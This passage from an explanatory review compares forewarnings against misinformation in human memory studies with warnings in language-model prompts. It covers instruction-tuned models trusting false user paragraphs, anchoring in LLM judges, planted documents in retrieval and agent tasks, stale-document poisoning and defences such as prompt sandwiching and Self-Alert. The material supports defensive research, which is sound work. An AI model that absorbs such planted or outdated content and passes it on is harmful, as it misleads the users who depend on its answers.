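A warning also has to counteract the model's training. A newly trained (base) model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction-tuning, further training on examples of requests and good responses. This teaches the model to give weight to whatever the user says, and Han and colleagues suspected that this might include false statements.

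They compared the four open models with their base versions, placing the false paragraph in a message from the user or in an earlier message from the assistant, as if the model had supplied it. All four base models were more easily misled by a paragraph from the assistant. After instruction-tuning, three of the four were more easily misled by a paragraph from the user, and the fourth, Qwen2.5, shifted less but in the same direction. On the 489 questions from the warning test, the instruction-tuned models were 16 to 40 percentage points more likely than their base versions to accept a false paragraph from the user.

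The reversal is clearest in Llama 3. Its base version accepted the false answer 66 percent of the time when the paragraph came from the assistant and 52 percent when it came from the user. The tuned version accepted it 47 percent of the time from the assistant and 77 percent from the user. GPT-4o, whose base version is not public, accepted it 28 percent of the time from the assistant and 56 percent from the user. Comparisons with base models are imperfect because those models have no built-in format for separate speakers, so the researchers had to make one up.

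The mathematics experiment supports the same conclusion. Besides the corrective instruction, the researchers tested one that told the models to follow the user's equations. With that instruction, accuracy fell by 16 to 65 percent, almost the same range as with no instruction about the equations (13 to 66 percent). Models without a warning already seem to treat a user's equations as something to follow.

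If so, a forewarning works partly by cancelling an unstated instruction to rely on the user. That may be why it works so well on GPT-5 and so poorly on small models that follow system prompts loosely. But a warned model still trusts some sources more than others. In Han and colleagues' experiment, every model except Qwen2.5 kept the same order of trust after the warning, so GPT-4o was still most likely to believe the user.

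These results are only a rough guide for retrieval systems, which search for documents and pass them to the model. Han and colleagues supplied one false document at a time. A search normally returns several documents, most of them probably accurate, and they arrive in a tool message instead of a user message. The accurate documents might help a warned model spot the false one, or the model might reject an accurate one. Han and colleagues mention other defences that use the extra documents, such as checking whether a large collection of texts agrees on the answer. A warning could tell the model to make the same comparison, but theirs referred only to the model's own knowledge, which doesn't help with recent events or anything else the model never learned.

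When Han and colleagues lengthened the document with a second and a third paragraph of false argument, the models did not consistently become easier to mislead. An attacker apparently gains little from adding more arguments, at least when the question has a short factual answer.

The style of a false claim matters more than a warning. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study with more than a million prompts, in which researchers put false medical claims into realistic hospital notes and social media discussions. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, the models were particularly easy to mislead when a claim was written in professional clinical language. A general warning gives a model little help with such a claim, because the claim is written in the same style as the true statements around it.

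Labelling the source does not remove its influence either. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the proportion of answers choosing that drug from 35 percent (B in the formula) to 47.6 percent (W), an increase of 12.6 percentage points. An advertisement need not be false, and a label is weaker than a warning because it identifies the source without asking the model to discount it. Calculating how much the label helped would also require U, the result for the same advertisement without its label.

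### Earlier scores and labels

Many companies now use language models as judges, to grade other models' work or to check content against rules. If the prompt includes an earlier evaluation's result, the judge may copy that result. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on eight models with 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews and creative writing. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a particular score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

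Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for the largest Llama to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores dropped by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried an unusually direct warning on GPT-4.1, telling it to "disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata", which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tested it on a single summary, with 100 ratings in each condition. Without the warning, the note lowered the average rating from 4.25 to 3.82, a drop of 0.43. With the warning, the average fell from 4.50 to 4.04, a drop of 0.46, so the warning did not reduce the note's effect.

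The formula from the first section can overstate a warning's effect because it compares the warned result with an unwarned baseline. Here the warning made GPT-4.1 more generous to the summary whether or not the note was there, but the formula gives a reduction of about half in the note's influence (U is 3.82, W is 4.04 and B is 4.25). When a warning changes answers about clean material, researchers also have to measure the baseline with the warning in place. Few of the other experiments report that figure.

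The warning had one of its intended effects, which was to stop the size of the earlier score from influencing the new one. Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. But even with it, GPT-4.1 still seems to have marked the summary down for being a revision of failed work. Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say which part of the note was responsible, because it contained an attempt number as well as a score. When the prompt asked the model to assess each criterion step by step before scoring, instead of giving the warning, the drop grew to 0.63.

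The same warning worked much better on a task with right and wrong answers. Infobip, the messaging company where the researchers work, has a system that classifies messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that the original system had classified correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a false label for each, presented as the result of an earlier check. The false labels lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the false labels, so by this measure the warning removed their whole effect.

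The label still influenced some judgments even though accuracy was equal. Among the messages that GPT-4.1 judged correctly without the label, it switched to the false label on 17 of 167 when there was no warning and on 7 of 163 with the warning, a 58 percent reduction in the rate. Other changes must have happened to correct enough errors to offset the seven new ones. The accuracy result is also uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

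For another 222 messages, the false labels were actual mistakes by the original system. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake 66 percent of the time when it did not see the label and 82 percent of the time when it did, a difference of 16 percentage points. The warning cut this difference about in half, to 8 points.

The two tasks probably differ because the model can compare a label such as "prohibited" with the message and find that they don't match. When a summary that deserves 4.2 receives 3.8, there is no such contradiction for a warned judge to notice. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the scoring test used one text and both tests of the warning used one model.

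### Model strength

Stronger models generally benefit more from a warning. It removed a larger share of the false content's effect in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and a larger share in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini. In the mathematics test, the share rose with size across the four Llama models. Size is only a rough guide, since the warning did nothing for the larger Mixtral model and little for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. How these models learned to handle instructions may matter as much as their size.

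The evidence is less clear on whether stronger models accept fewer falsehoods without a warning. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the February 2026 study of hospital notes and social media, states that larger models tended to be harder to mislead, with exceptions. GPT-5 seems to be another exception, since it accepted more invented details than GPT-4o. If a new model accepts more falsehoods by default, a warning will not necessarily work less well on it.

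*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports another Mount Sinai experiment, in which 19 of 20 models made fewer potentially harmful choices after a brief safety reminder. The overall rate of such choices fell from 16.6 to 10.1 percent, a relative drop of 39 percent. The models were responding to prepared clinical instructions, not planted facts, so the result is better evidence of how readily models act on a reminder than of how well they detect falsehoods.

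GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model that any of these experiments tested on a planted falsehood with a warning in its prompt. None of them tested the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has continued, a warning should now remove nearly all of the influence of a crude invention like neurostatin. But that extrapolates from two models in one laboratory's test, and invented medical terms are among the easier falsehoods to catch, because a model that knows a lot of medicine can tell that the terms don't exist.

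Greater strength should help much less when the model can't check the claim. If a planted document gives the wrong deadline, the strongest model is no better at identifying the right date than the weakest. The false notices Kanaan and colleagues wrote for agents are of this kind. A warned model can doubt such a claim, but it will have the same reason to doubt a true one.

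## When the warning comes, and how long it lasts

In most of the experiments described so far, the warning came before the false statement. A developer could also put it after a document or next to the user's question, or repeat it throughout a long task. Psychologists have tested different timings on people, and their results at first seem to conflict. There is less evidence on language models, but the way they process text gives some reason to expect that order matters.

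### Before or after the false report

In 1982 Greene, Flynn and Loftus showed people pictures of a burglary, had them read a paragraph containing wrong details, and then tested their memory of the pictures. A warning reduced errors if it came before the paragraph, but not if it came after. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) report in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* that the forewarned readers also spent longer on the paragraph.

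Four decades later, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with retracted claims in *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?*, which reported two experiments with 337 people. Some participants read a warning before the misinformation, some between the misinformation and its retraction, and some just before the questions. The forewarning reduced reliance on the false claim, but people who read either of the later warnings relied on it about as much as people who read none.

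The failure of the middle warning helps explain how a forewarning works. After the minibus experiments, Ecker and colleagues had suggested that a warning helps readers mark a claim as outdated when the correction arrives. Readers of the middle warning could have done this, since the retraction was still to come, but they did no better. The forewarning therefore probably acts while people read the claim, perhaps by discouraging them from building the rest of the story around it. The two experiments included only 337 people in total, though, so a small benefit from the later warnings could have gone undetected.

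In eyewitness experiments, post-warnings often do work, cutting the misinformation effect by about half on average. This is probably because an eyewitness has an original memory to return to. Someone who saw a rope tied to an umbrella and later heard it was tied to a bucket can discount what they heard and still have an answer. But by the time a post-warning arrives, a reader of the minibus story has already used the false claim about elderly passengers to explain the difficult rescue. If they discount that claim, they have no other explanation.

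Besides the success of the specific warning in the minibus experiment, the main difficulty for this explanation is that the post-warning failed in 1982 even though people had seen the burglary pictures and so had an original memory. The explanation probably holds in general, because this is one early result against the average of many later ones, but an original memory evidently doesn't guarantee that a post-warning will work.

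### What a forewarning changes during reading

Karanian and colleagues scanned people's brains as they heard false details. Their 43 participants watched 22 minutes of a silent film about a jewellery burglary, answered questions about it, and then listened in the scanner to a spoken summary. The summary gave a third of the 24 tested details correctly, a third wrongly and a third vaguely (the rope was tied to "an object"). Before listening, about half the participants read that nobody had been able to verify the summary and that they should answer only from the film.

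On questions about the wrongly described details, unwarned listeners chose the false answer 52 percent of the time and forewarned listeners 29 percent. As a baseline, unwarned listeners who heard a vague summary chose the same false answers 18 percent of the time. The forewarning therefore removed (52 − 29) / (52 − 18), or 68 percent, of the misinformation's influence, compared with perhaps 8 percent for the forewarning without a retraction in the minibus experiments. The large difference makes sense if a warning works mainly by prompting people to return to what they already know.

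The scans showed that when forewarned listeners heard a wrong detail, they had more activity than the others in a part of the right frontal lobe that earlier studies link to remembering where information came from. They also had less activity throughout the summary in a left frontal region that the researchers link to attention. Karanian and colleagues conclude that a forewarning makes people attend less to the account as a whole but tag the details that contradict their memory.

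Listeners with more activity in the first region and less in the second also remembered the film better on the misleading questions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the correlations combine both groups. The warning changed brain activity and improved accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The idea that people pay less attention is also hard to reconcile with the 1982 readers, who slowed down, though the difference may be only that listeners cannot slow a recording.

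### How long the protection lasts

In the experiments by Buczel and colleagues, the benefit of the forewarning faded, and reliance on the false claim rose over the seven days after the first test. Psychologists call a similar pattern the sleeper effect. According to *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), people may keep the core of a false message while the warning or correction that came with it fades. The participants in the Buczel experiments still remembered the retraction, so it was more likely the warning that faded, or the extra care it had prompted.

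A delay before the warning may matter more than a delay after it. *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, by Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, reports two online experiments that used the same burglary film, with about 120 people in each. Half the participants took a memory test before they heard the misleading summary. Earlier work had shown that such a test makes people more suggestible, possibly because they then listen more closely to the summary. In the first experiment, a warning straight after the summary cut the tested participants' rate of reporting false details from 58 to 38 percent. In the second, the warning came 24 hours after the summary and had no significant effect.

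The second result does not clearly support the researchers' conclusion that delay eliminated the benefit. Among the same kind of participants, the delayed warning was followed by a fall from 51 to 37 percent. The experiments are too small to rule out chance as the reason this 14-point fall was smaller than the 20-point fall without a delay. A 2022 study by Chan, O'Donnell and Manley, which Wulff and colleagues cite, provides better support. A warning given soon after the misinformation still worked when the memory test came 48 hours later, but a late warning did not.

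Detailed corrections seem to last longer than general warnings. Greene and Murphy (a different Greene from the 1982 study) showed people made-up news stories about COVID-19, such as a claim that coffee protects against severe symptoms. Some participants first saw a general notice that not all news is accurate, which did not affect any of the results. At the end, the researchers told everyone in detail which stories were false. When 1,547 of the participants returned a week later, they believed those stories less than before and were less inclined to believe new false ones. For ethical reasons, every participant received the explanation, so there was no comparison group, and some of the decline might have happened anyway.

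### Why order could matter in a language model

A language model receives its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. In each layer, a process called attention adds information from other tokens, but only from those that came earlier in the prompt.

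Suppose a prompt contains a warning, then the doctor's note about serum neurostatin, then the question. When the model processes the word "neurostatin", it can draw on the warning, so the numbers it stores for that word may already reflect some doubt. If the warning comes after the note, those numbers are the same as they would be without a warning, because later text cannot change them.

Whether the warning comes before or after the note, the model writes its answer last and can attend to both. A post-warning can therefore still work, but only by affecting the tokens that follow it, while a forewarning can affect both how the model reads the note and how it writes the answer. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can partly compensate for a late warning by restating the claim, because the restated words come after the warning.

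A post-warning has its own advantage because less text separates it from the answer. We can therefore tell from the design of a transformer that the two positions can have different effects, but not which is better.

Within a single prompt, a warning does not decay as it would in human memory. The numbers the model stores for it are the same after 50,000 tokens as after 50. But attention divides a fixed total among all the available tokens, so a short warning may receive a smaller share as the text grows. Information is lost only when an application deletes or summarises earlier parts of the conversation.

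If a document turns out to be suspect after a model has read it, the application can insert a warning above the document and run the model again. Unlike a person, the model then processes the document as if for the first time, so the post-warning becomes a forewarning.

### Old values that keep coming back

Some of the best evidence on how models handle outdated text comes from *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), in which models read a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". Each of 46 categories had between 3 and 400 successive values, and the models had to report the latest value in each. Their accuracy kept falling as old values accumulated, whereas human accuracy on similar tasks levels off. Most of the models' errors were earlier values from the right category, but on very long lists they also invented values.

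Wang and Sun then added an instruction to forget all the previous values of a category, placing it after most of the old values. With 100 values per category, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Errors also began to cluster around the instruction, because models often reported a value from just before it. The instruction seems to have drawn the models' attention to the entries they were supposed to ignore.

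When the researchers prompted models to identify where the answer would be, the models correctly identified the end of the list but were no better at reporting the answer, so misunderstanding the task was not the problem.

The most effective remedy imitated a finished conversation. The researchers inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant, and a new user message that introduced the remaining entries as a fresh task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 values per category as it had on 30 to 45 without the addition. Telling the models that one session had ended and another had begun made little difference. Evidently they responded more to the structure of the conversation than to a statement about it.

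Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave similar lists to 39 models and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both. With 300, it fell to 25 percent for first values and 3 percent for latest values. Every model did better overall on first values, while people in comparable experiments usually remember the newer item better.

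Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this happens because every later token can draw on an early one, which gives early text more chances to influence what follows. If so, a warning at the top of a prompt should have the same advantage. But they did not examine the models' internals to check, and the size of the difference varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 out of 188 on latest values and 178 on first values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 186. Some of the very low scores may have another cause, since the model gave no value in 42 percent of the errors on latest values.

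These failures resemble a failed retraction because the models could locate the current value and still report an old one, much as students in the warehouse fire experiments recalled the correction and still blamed the paint. A list of painters has no story in which a correction could leave a gap, so the result fits competition between old and new versions better than the gap explanation.

The resemblance is limited because a new entry replaces an old one without implying that the old one was ever false. Models also do well when few values compete, and a prompt with one false claim and one retraction is closer to the three-value list than to the 300-value list. The experiments therefore explain little about why a model relies on a single planted document. They are more relevant to an agent that has collected hundreds of tool results, many about the same thing, and has to use only the latest.

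### Moving the warning

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes closest to testing position directly. Five open models made 24 everyday office decisions, such as whether to publish a text after one proofread or ask for a second. Before some decisions, the models read a report of things going badly or well at other organisations. The reports shifted the models' choices even though they contained no information about the case in hand.

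The researchers then added the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically." They put it either before the report, in the system message (or its equivalent), or after the report, at the start of the final user message. The table shows how often the models chose the less cautious action.

| Position of the sentence | No report | Report of failures | Report of successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
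| Nowhere | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| System message, before the report | 38.1% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| User message, after the report | 30.4% | 23.6% | 52.5% |

Reports of failures lowered the rate by 14.1 percentage points without the warning sentence, by 10.9 points with the sentence before the report, and by 6.8 points with the sentence after it. The last drop is smaller mostly because the late sentence made the models more cautious even without a report, which left less room for a report of failures to make them more cautious still. With both the report and the late sentence, the models ended up further from their original 42.7 percent than with the report alone.

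The models had not learned to set the reports aside, since reports of successes raised the rate by 21.5 points without the warning sentence and by 22 to 24 points with it in either position. Zheng and colleagues call an apparent gain in resistance "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness" when it comes partly from a shift in the baseline. The late sentence clearly had more effect on behaviour, but there is little sign that it improved the models' use of evidence. Even the reductions for reports of failures were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.067).

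One position was also in the system message and the other in the user message, and that difference alone can change how well a model follows instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared the same 160 rules in the system prompt and at the start of the user's message. Moving them to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku, reduced it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. The best place for a warning may therefore differ between models.

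Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested position separately from message type, but moved the false statement instead of the warning. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered multiple-choice questions that it almost never got wrong on its own. A note naming a wrong answer caused errors on 11 percent of questions when it was in the system message and 22 percent when it came after the answer options. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the earlier position caused more errors, with a rate of 67 percent just before the question and 40 percent after the options. Moving a note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message, which hardly changes its position, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points.

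If a warning behaves like the short note, it should work best close to the answer. The comparison is loose, because the note contains an answer the model can copy, while a warning only gives it a reason for doubt. Ni's other result, that arguments did less harm to this model when it had already read the question, may be more useful in practice because planted documents usually contain arguments.

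### Something to return to

Ni also tested a rough equivalent of the eyewitness's original memory, using questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model first answered each question without advice. Ni then copied its reasoning and answer into a new prompt, ahead of the false advice. False advice with an argument turned 40 percent of correct answers into wrong ones without the copy, and 21 percent with it. For false advice without an argument, the figures were 28 percent and 2 percent. The copy gave similar protection when Ni presented it as another participant's solution, so the effect didn't depend on labeling the answer as the model's own.

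This protection also makes the model's own errors harder to correct. When its first answer was wrong, a short note giving the right answer corrected 80 percent of the errors without the copy and only 23 percent with it. The parallel with people is imperfect, because in the experiments by Wulff and colleagues, a memory test before the misleading summary made people more likely to report false details.

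*GeoContext* (2026) shows more directly how a warning's effect depends on other evidence. Models had to identify where a photograph was taken, and the prompt included a hint about the location. Warning them that the hint might be wrong reduced how often they repeated it, from 29 to 21 percent for illegible images and from 19 to 13 percent for legible ones, a relative drop of around 30 percent in both cases. But every model's accuracy benefited more from the warning when the image was legible. Like the minibus readers, models given illegible images relied less on the hint but had no better evidence to use.

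### Long conversations

An agent may read a warning at the start of a task and then work for hours. There is good evidence that models follow instructions of any kind less closely as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. A common explanation is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows.

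Restating an instruction can get a model to follow it again. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit in its second and third replies, as the user made conflicting requests about style. After a reminder in the fourth turn, it immediately kept to the limit again. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout, so a stronger model may need fewer reminders.

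Some developers already repeat instructions to defend against planted commands. *RAISED* (2026) describes prompt sandwiching, in which the application adds a reminder of the user's task after every tool result, so that the reminder is the last thing the model reads before it continues. A developer could repeat a warning in the same way, but the evidence for doing so is indirect, because a warning is meant to make the model judge what it has just read rather than remind it what to do next.

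Another option is to change how the conversation presents the old claim. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined 167 cases in which small open models had already accepted a falsehood. The models repeated their false answer in 70 cases when the conversation history kept that answer and stated the claim as a plain assertion, but in only 13 when the history presented the claim as an unverified quotation. The label may not account for the whole difference, because seeing its own false answer probably made a model more likely to repeat it. Still, the 81 percent reduction is much larger than any Wang and Sun achieved by telling models to forget. A label also has an advantage over a warning at the top of the prompt, because it stays beside the claim however long the conversation becomes.

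### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test that places the same warning about false content at different points in a prompt. Such a test could use one sentence, such as "Some statements in this document may be false", and compare five conditions: no warning, a warning in the system prompt, one just before the document, one just after it, and one on each side. In the last three conditions, the warning and the document should be in the same user message, so that message type can't explain any differences among them.

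Every condition would also need a version with an accurate document, to show whether the warning just makes the model doubt everything. Some of the false claims should contradict facts the model knows, and others should be impossible to check. If models resemble people here, a warning given after the document should work relatively well against the first kind and poorly against the second.

Reading order and closeness to the answer are harder to separate, since a warning before the document is always further from the answer than one after it. Researchers could vary the amount of neutral text between the document and the question, which changes the distance without changing the order. The extra text should make little difference if a forewarning changes how the model reads the document, but should weaken the effect if the warning works only when the model writes its answer. Running the same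 conditions at the beginning and end of a long agent task would show whether warnings fade as other instructions do.

Until someone runs this test, putting a warning before and after an untrusted document is a reasonable default, because the warnings can affect both how the model reads the document and how it answers. A developer who adds the second warning should check how it changes the model's answers about accurate documents.

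## How much the warning says

A warning can be as general as "some of this may be false" or as specific as "there is no such test as serum neurostatin," and the two differ greatly in how much they help a reader. In the minibus experiments, a warning that explained the continued influence effect worked better than a general one about careless journalism. Eyewitness researchers have compared a wider range of wordings, and developers can apply the same scale to prompts.

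### From "may be false" to "this is false"

In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) sort post-warnings by how precisely they locate the falsehood. The least specific kind mentions only that falsehoods are possible. In the 1982 burglary experiment, some readers learned that an inexperienced police cadet had written the report, so parts might be inaccurate. A more specific kind states that falsehoods are definitely present, as when Zaragoza and Lane (1994) told people that some items in an earlier set of questions had not been in the slides.

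At the next level, the warning rules out the whole source. Lindsay (1990) told people that the story they had read did not contain the correct answer to any question on the test. The most specific warnings name the false detail. Wright (1993) told people that the narrative had one incorrect fact and that the woman in the slides did not have cereal with her breakfast.

A warning at any level of detail can also include an explanation of why someone planted the falsehood, which Blank and Launay call enlightenment. This resembles the debriefing at the end of an experiment, except that people hear it before the memory test. A warning can also include a reason to distrust the source, such as the cadet's inexperience or a driver's interest in avoiding blame for an accident.

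Blank and Launay combined 155 results from 25 papers on warnings that people read just before the test. On average, a warning reduced the misinformation effect to 43 percent of its usual size. This figure understates the benefit because it compares odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Warnings lowered the odds ratio for accepting false details from 4.84 to 2.10, but even a perfect warning would have lowered it only to 1, which is 21 percent of 4.84.

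Plain percentages give a clearer picture. Without a warning, people who had read a false detail accepted it 42.3 percent of the time, and people who had not read it gave the same wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time. With a warning, the figures were 28.5 and 19.5 percent. The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 9, so the warnings removed 63 percent of the influence. (With the unwarned baseline, as in the formula from the first section, the share is 56 percent.)

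The level of detail in a warning made no significant difference to how well it worked. It seemed to affect acceptance of false details, but that difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15) once Blank and Launay left out one unusual study of children. The evidence is weakest for the most specific warnings, which name the false detail, because only two papers used them and their results differ.

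In Wright's experiment, a warning that named the cereal raised correct answers on a multiple-choice test from 51 to 81 percent. People who had never read about cereal scored 86 percent, so the warning recovered 30 of the 35 percentage points lost to the misinformation. The share of people who chose the cereal fell from 43 percent without the warning to zero with it.

In the other paper, Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall (2003) asked people to recall the original detail without giving them any options. Although these people knew which detail was false, they did worse than people who had never read it. In one experiment, they recalled the right detail 40 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who hadn't read the false one. Eakin and colleagues think the false detail interferes with recalling the true one. People can easily avoid a falsehood once someone has named it, but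 they still need the right answer, which Wright's test included among the options.

Only enlightenment made a significant difference. In the three papers that used it, no significant misinformation effect remained after the warning. But three papers is a small number, and in a more cautious analysis the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for memory of the original details and 0.08 for acceptance of the false ones). Discrediting the source made no difference on average, because the misinformation effect nearly disappeared in some of those studies and stayed strong in others.

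The studies in all these comparisons also differed in their films, questions and delays, so an effect of the warning's wording could easily go undetected. An experiment that changes only the wording is better evidence.

### Marking the dangerous questions

Higham, Blank and Luna report two such experiments in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*. In the first, 48 students saw 15 pictures of a staged murder scene, each followed by a short description. The descriptions gave false versions of half of the 30 details on the later test, such as a bungalow where the picture showed a two-storey house. Before the test, all the students read that the descriptions contained some inaccurate details. For half of the students, the test also marked the questions about those details in red and the others in green.

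The colours showed which questions might be misleading but not which answer was false. With only the general warning, students answered 78 percent of the safe questions correctly and 59 percent of the misleading ones. With the colours, they scored 75 and 71 percent, and the gap between the two was small enough to be chance. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so we can tell that the specific warning worked better but not what share of the misinformation's influence either warning removed.

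After the test, the students marked the questions on which they had noticed a contradiction between the picture and the description. Both groups had noticed 38 percent of the false details, and on those they were right at least 90 percent of the time. Of the false details they had not noticed, students with the colours got 58 percent right, and students with only the general warning got 39 percent, which is worse than guessing between two options. They were also as confident in their wrong answers to these questions as in their right ones.

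Higham and colleagues propose that a general warning leads people to look for two conflicting details. If only one comes to mind, they assume the question is safe and report that detail, which may be false. When a question is red, they know to keep looking. Part of the pattern has a simpler cause, since people who remember a detail well can more easily answer a question about it and notice when a description gets it wrong. But noticing the contradiction still predicted accuracy after Higham and colleagues allowed for how memorable each detail was.

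In a two-option test, students could also have improved their scores by switching away from their preferred answer whenever a question was red. In the second experiment, 44 students wrote their own answers, which made this harder. On misleading questions, students with the general warning gave the false detail 25 percent of the time and those with the colours 13 percent, compared with 8 or 9 percent on safe questions. The colours also raised correct recall on misleading questions to 47 percent, compared with 39 percent on safe ones, probably because students searched their memories harder when they saw red.

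A recent experiment found little benefit from the least specific level of warning. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 298 people watched four similar videos of an undercover surveillance mission, then heard another agent's account of the first mission. Some of its false details came from one of the other three missions, and some were new. Before the memory tests, half the participants read a warning that people's reports can include mistakes and that they should rely on what they remembered from the first mission.

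The warning did not increase the number of correct answers in any of three tests. It reduced acceptance of false details only in the multiple-choice test, and only when the details were entirely new. The average number of these accepted fell from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two, while the average for details borrowed from another mission barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.31. The reduction for new details may be partly luck, since it was one benefit among many comparisons.

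Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the warning may have been too general, or that the missions may have been too similar for people to tell which mission each detail came from. Because they tested only one wording, their results can't separate these explanations. An agent handling a dozen similar invoices could also mix up details, because a figure from the wrong invoice looks as genuine as the right one.

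### What a developer would have to know

The table applies the scale to a prompt for the doctor's note that reports raised serum neurostatin. It also includes a warning that, like the red and green questions, falls between stating that a falsehood is present and naming it.

| Level | Warning in the prompt | What the developer must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | "Some statements in this note may be false." | Nothing about this note |
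| Present | "At least one statement in this note is false." | That the note contains a falsehood |
| Located | "One of the laboratory results is false. The rest of the note is accurate." | Which part contains it |
| Whole source ruled out | "None of the laboratory results in this note is correct." | That every result is wrong |
| Named | "The serum neurostatin result is false. No such test exists." | The falsehood itself |

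An enlightening warning might read "A researcher added an invented test to this note to see whether AI systems would explain it", but the developer could write that only if they knew who planted the falsehood and why. A warning that discredits the source would require the developer to know something about whoever wrote the note.

Only the first warning can honestly go into every prompt. The others are claims about a particular note, so a developer who used them everywhere would misinform the model whenever the note was accurate. The last warning is the most effective, but to write it the developer must already have found the falsehood, and could then delete or correct the line instead.

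Blank and Launay point out the same difficulty in police work. Experimenters can name a false detail because they planted it themselves, but an investigator rarely knows what a witness has heard from others. An investigator who did know would recognise the false detail in the testimony, with or without a warning.

Naming the falsehood is still useful when the developer cannot remove it. A known hoax may appear on hundreds of web pages, for example, and a single line in the system prompt could warn about all of them. But this protects only against falsehoods that somebody has already identified, and an attacker can invent new ones.

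A located warning is more realistic because a developer may not know which statement is false but often knows where strangers can write, such as in product reviews, forum comments or the free-text box on a form. Higham and colleagues similarly suggest that news readers can treat certain topics as more likely to attract false reports. However, their own warnings were always right about which questions were dangerous, and a developer would sometimes guess wrong. The system might then scrutinize a planted line outside the marked area less than it would have with a general warning.

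Another solution is to have the model look for the falsehood before it answers, so that the warning can depend on what it finds.

### Checking the question first

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, tested this with EchoMist, a collection of questions that presuppose a false claim. One is how far from a 5G tower a person should live to avoid radiation. A good answer has to reject the assumption that the towers emit harmful radiation, even though the user didn't ask about it. GPT-4 went along with the false assumption in 37 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, in 26 percent.

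Ignorance only partly explained why models went along with false assumptions. When Guo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether claims were true, it answered correctly 82 percent of the time, yet it went along with the false assumption in 57 percent of its answers to the EchoMist questions. GPT-5 showed the same gap between ability and behaviour with invented medical details.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, Self-Alert, uses this ability in two passes. In the first, the model reads the question and reports whether it contains possible misinformation, answering yes if it is unsure. If the answer is yes, the system prompt for the second pass includes a warning that the question "might contain misinformation". This helps because the model is much better at judging an assumption when it has to than at noticing an unstated one.

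Self-Alert improved GPT-4's performance by 13.4 percent. Searching the web and giving the model a summary of the results improved it by 15.7 percent, and also helped weaker models more than Self-Alert did. With either method, more than half of the answers still accepted the false claim or failed to correct it properly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better on the same questions.

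The caution itself is at the least specific level of the scale. Self-Alert is more specific because the caution appears only when the model has found something suspicious, much as only some of the test questions were red. Guo and colleagues did not test the same caution on every question, so we can't tell how much the first pass contributed. They also didn't have the model identify the suspicious claim in the first pass and include it in the second. That would produce a warning at the most specific level without requiring any knowledge from the developer, but if the first pass was mistaken, the model would get a confident warning against a true claim.

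Self-Alert depends on the model's own knowledge. Most of the models accepted more than 70 percent of false claims that first circulated in 2025, after most of their training data ended. A first pass can help with such claims only if the model flags them as uncertain. A web search may not settle the matter either, because it may find only the planted page.

### Stating when a document stopped applying

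Outdated documents show what a model can do when it does receive the missing knowledge. They were once correct, so they are not planted misinformation, but they can mislead a model in the same way, and an attacker could use one without making anything up. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases where official guidance had changed, across medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They gave models a document with the old guidance and counted how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

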